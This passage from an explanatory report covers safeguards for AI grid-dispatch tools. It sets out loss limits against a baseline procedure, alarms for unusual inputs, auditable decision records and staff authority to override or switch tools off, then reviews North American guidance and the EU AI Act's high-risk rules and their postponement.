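People are part of the fallback, and they can get out of practice. New York's regulators have warned of a "growing dependency" on AI among utilities. A grid operator could help keep its staff in practice by regularly running the grid without the tool for a few hours. For now, staff may find the tool harder to understand than the grid. ERCOT has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, and few of its staff are ready to develop or use machine-learning software.

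#### A limit on losses

The operator should state how much worse the tool may do than the present procedure before that procedure takes over again. The projection and switching methods can enforce such a limit on cost. For one day, the operator might allow $50,000 of extra cost, but no additional unserved demand and no use of the reserve set aside for plant failures. Limiting each of these separately prevents savings on fuel from hiding a shortage.

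NextEra may already have much of the data needed to report on this, because Grid Composer compares manual and AI-optimised decisions. The company could publish the difference for each day as well as the total. A saving of $20 million over the roughly 244 days to early September averages about $82,000 a day. That average could come from a small saving every day, or from large savings on most days and a few losses of several million dollars.

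The operator needs to define the old procedure before the comparison starts. Otherwise, after a bad day, the company could argue that its staff would have made the same mistake.

#### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Two of ERCOT's possible projects would help here. One would identify weather in which net demand forecasts are likely to be wrong, and the other would detect measurements that don't fit the equipment they come from.

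ERCOT found that wrong inputs to its conventional dispatch software caused most of the pricing errors it examined. A learned policy would receive similar data and might respond to an error unexpectedly. The alarm should therefore check combinations of inputs as well as single values, since two individually ordinary values may never have occurred together.

Too many alarms would make the system useless. A tool that sets outputs every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If ten independent alarms each go off wrongly for 1% of those decisions, staff will see about 29 false alarms a day and may start to ignore them. It also helps to decide in advance what each alarm does, so that a mild one could add reserve and a serious one could return control to the old procedure.

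#### Records of each decision

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reported that uneven results and a lack of auditable records were holding back wider use of AI by utilities. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it and why. This is one person's judgement, but a utility without such records would have serious difficulty investigating a failure.

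An opinion article in Utility Dive gives the example of a network security tool that might reduce 10,000 suspicious events a day to 500 alerts. Auditors may ask why it dismissed the other 9,500, and most utilities would have no answer. The equivalent question for dispatch is why a tool left a plant switched off, and a record of only the plants it started would not answer it.

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the inputs exactly as they arrived, the model version, the grid limits at the time, the proposed outputs and any changes staff made. Later corrections to the data must not overwrite the originals, because the tool's decision was based on the original values. The baseline's proposed output is also useful, since it shows whether the old procedure would have led to the same mistake.

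Storing all this is easy for a small policy like the one Li and colleagues trained. It is harder for a system like NextEra's, which takes in roughly half a trillion data points a day. At four bytes each, that would be about two terabytes daily. The operator can save space by keeping only the data the model used, if it can identify them.

Rerunning a model on the same inputs shows what it did, but not why. ERCOT blames the slow adoption of machine learning partly on the difficulty of explaining a model's results, and describes several methods that may help. One, called SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a result, such as how many megawatts of a demand forecast came from the temperature. Another searches for a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. It might show that the policy would have started a plant if the evening forecast had been 300 MW higher.

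These methods explain the model's behaviour but don't show whether a decision was sensible. A language model is even harder to investigate because it may give a different answer when asked the same question again, so the operator has to save the original answer and every action that followed from it.

#### Staff with the authority and time to intervene

Wilson said Santee Cooper wants to "automate the routine" while people remain responsible for managing risk. The utility also plans to let AI agents carry out some multi-step tasks on their own. Utility Dive asked which processes the utility would automate and did not immediately get an answer. Before the tool goes into use, a control room needs to know which processes will be automated and which job title has the authority to switch the tool off.

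Staff with authority over the tool's decisions also need time to review them. Spending one minute on each of 288 daily decisions would take nearly five hours, and staff would probably approve most of them without much thought. It may be better to let the tool make small changes within fixed limits and require staff approval when its decision differs greatly from the baseline or would leave a slow-starting plant off.

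Human intervention can also make things worse. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's staff improved the demand forecast for one day and then misjudged demand for the next. The operator should record what the tool proposed even when staff reject it, so that it can later compare the proposal with what staff chose instead.

T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* quotes Mike Kerrigan of the utility Southern Company as saying that adoption takes hold when employees and AI achieve more together than either could alone. A grid operator can test this by comparing how staff alone, the tool alone, and staff who can see the tool's advice handle the same past days. Staff with the tool's advice should do best, especially on difficult days.

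### Rules in North America

North American rules already require control rooms to be staffed by certified system operators, who have the authority to make real-time decisions. These operators can't pass that responsibility on to software.

NERC's May 2026 guideline, *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads*, covers how big new electricity customers affect the grid. It is voluntary and also addresses the companies that build and own these customers' facilities, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). It isn't a standard for AI that advises dispatchers.

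CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has published more relevant advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Wills explains in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* that the first two of the four principles are to understand AI and to consider how to use it. The principles are guidance and set no numerical limit on errors or losses.

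On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and submit their AI policies. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare those policies with common governance frameworks. The commission's concerns include biased or invented results, faulty settings, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which roughly means that a system works in familiar conditions but fails in others.

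The commission's definition of AI includes software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it covers both demand forecasts and learned policies. However, the order applies to utilities, while a separate grid operator, NYISO, dispatches New York's power plants. An inventory would also include a tool's worst-day performance only if the commission asked for it.

### The EU's AI Act

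The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure.

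It is unclear whether a dispatch policy fits this description. A tool that cuts off some customers to prevent a wider blackout probably does. A tool that lowers fuel costs looks less like a safety component, and its owner could argue that it isn't one because a grid can't function without dispatch. A net demand forecast may fall outside the category, even though a bad one can lead to a shortage.

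If a tool does count as high-risk, the 2024 text covers several of the needs above, though not all of them.

| Need | Rule for high-risk AI in the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| Fallback | Systems must be robust, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this |
| Records | Systems must create logs automatically, and users must keep them for at least six months |
| Human authority | Trained people must be able to override or stop the system |
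| Limit on losses against the present procedure | None |

An operator that deleted its logs after the six-month minimum could not compare a policy's decisions in one winter with those in the next. The Act also requires developers to address feedback loops in systems that continue to learn, which are also a risk for retrained dispatch policies.

These duties were due to apply to electricity supply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Until 2 December 2027, the Act doesn't require a European grid operator to keep a dispatch tool's logs or to appoint someone who can switch it off.
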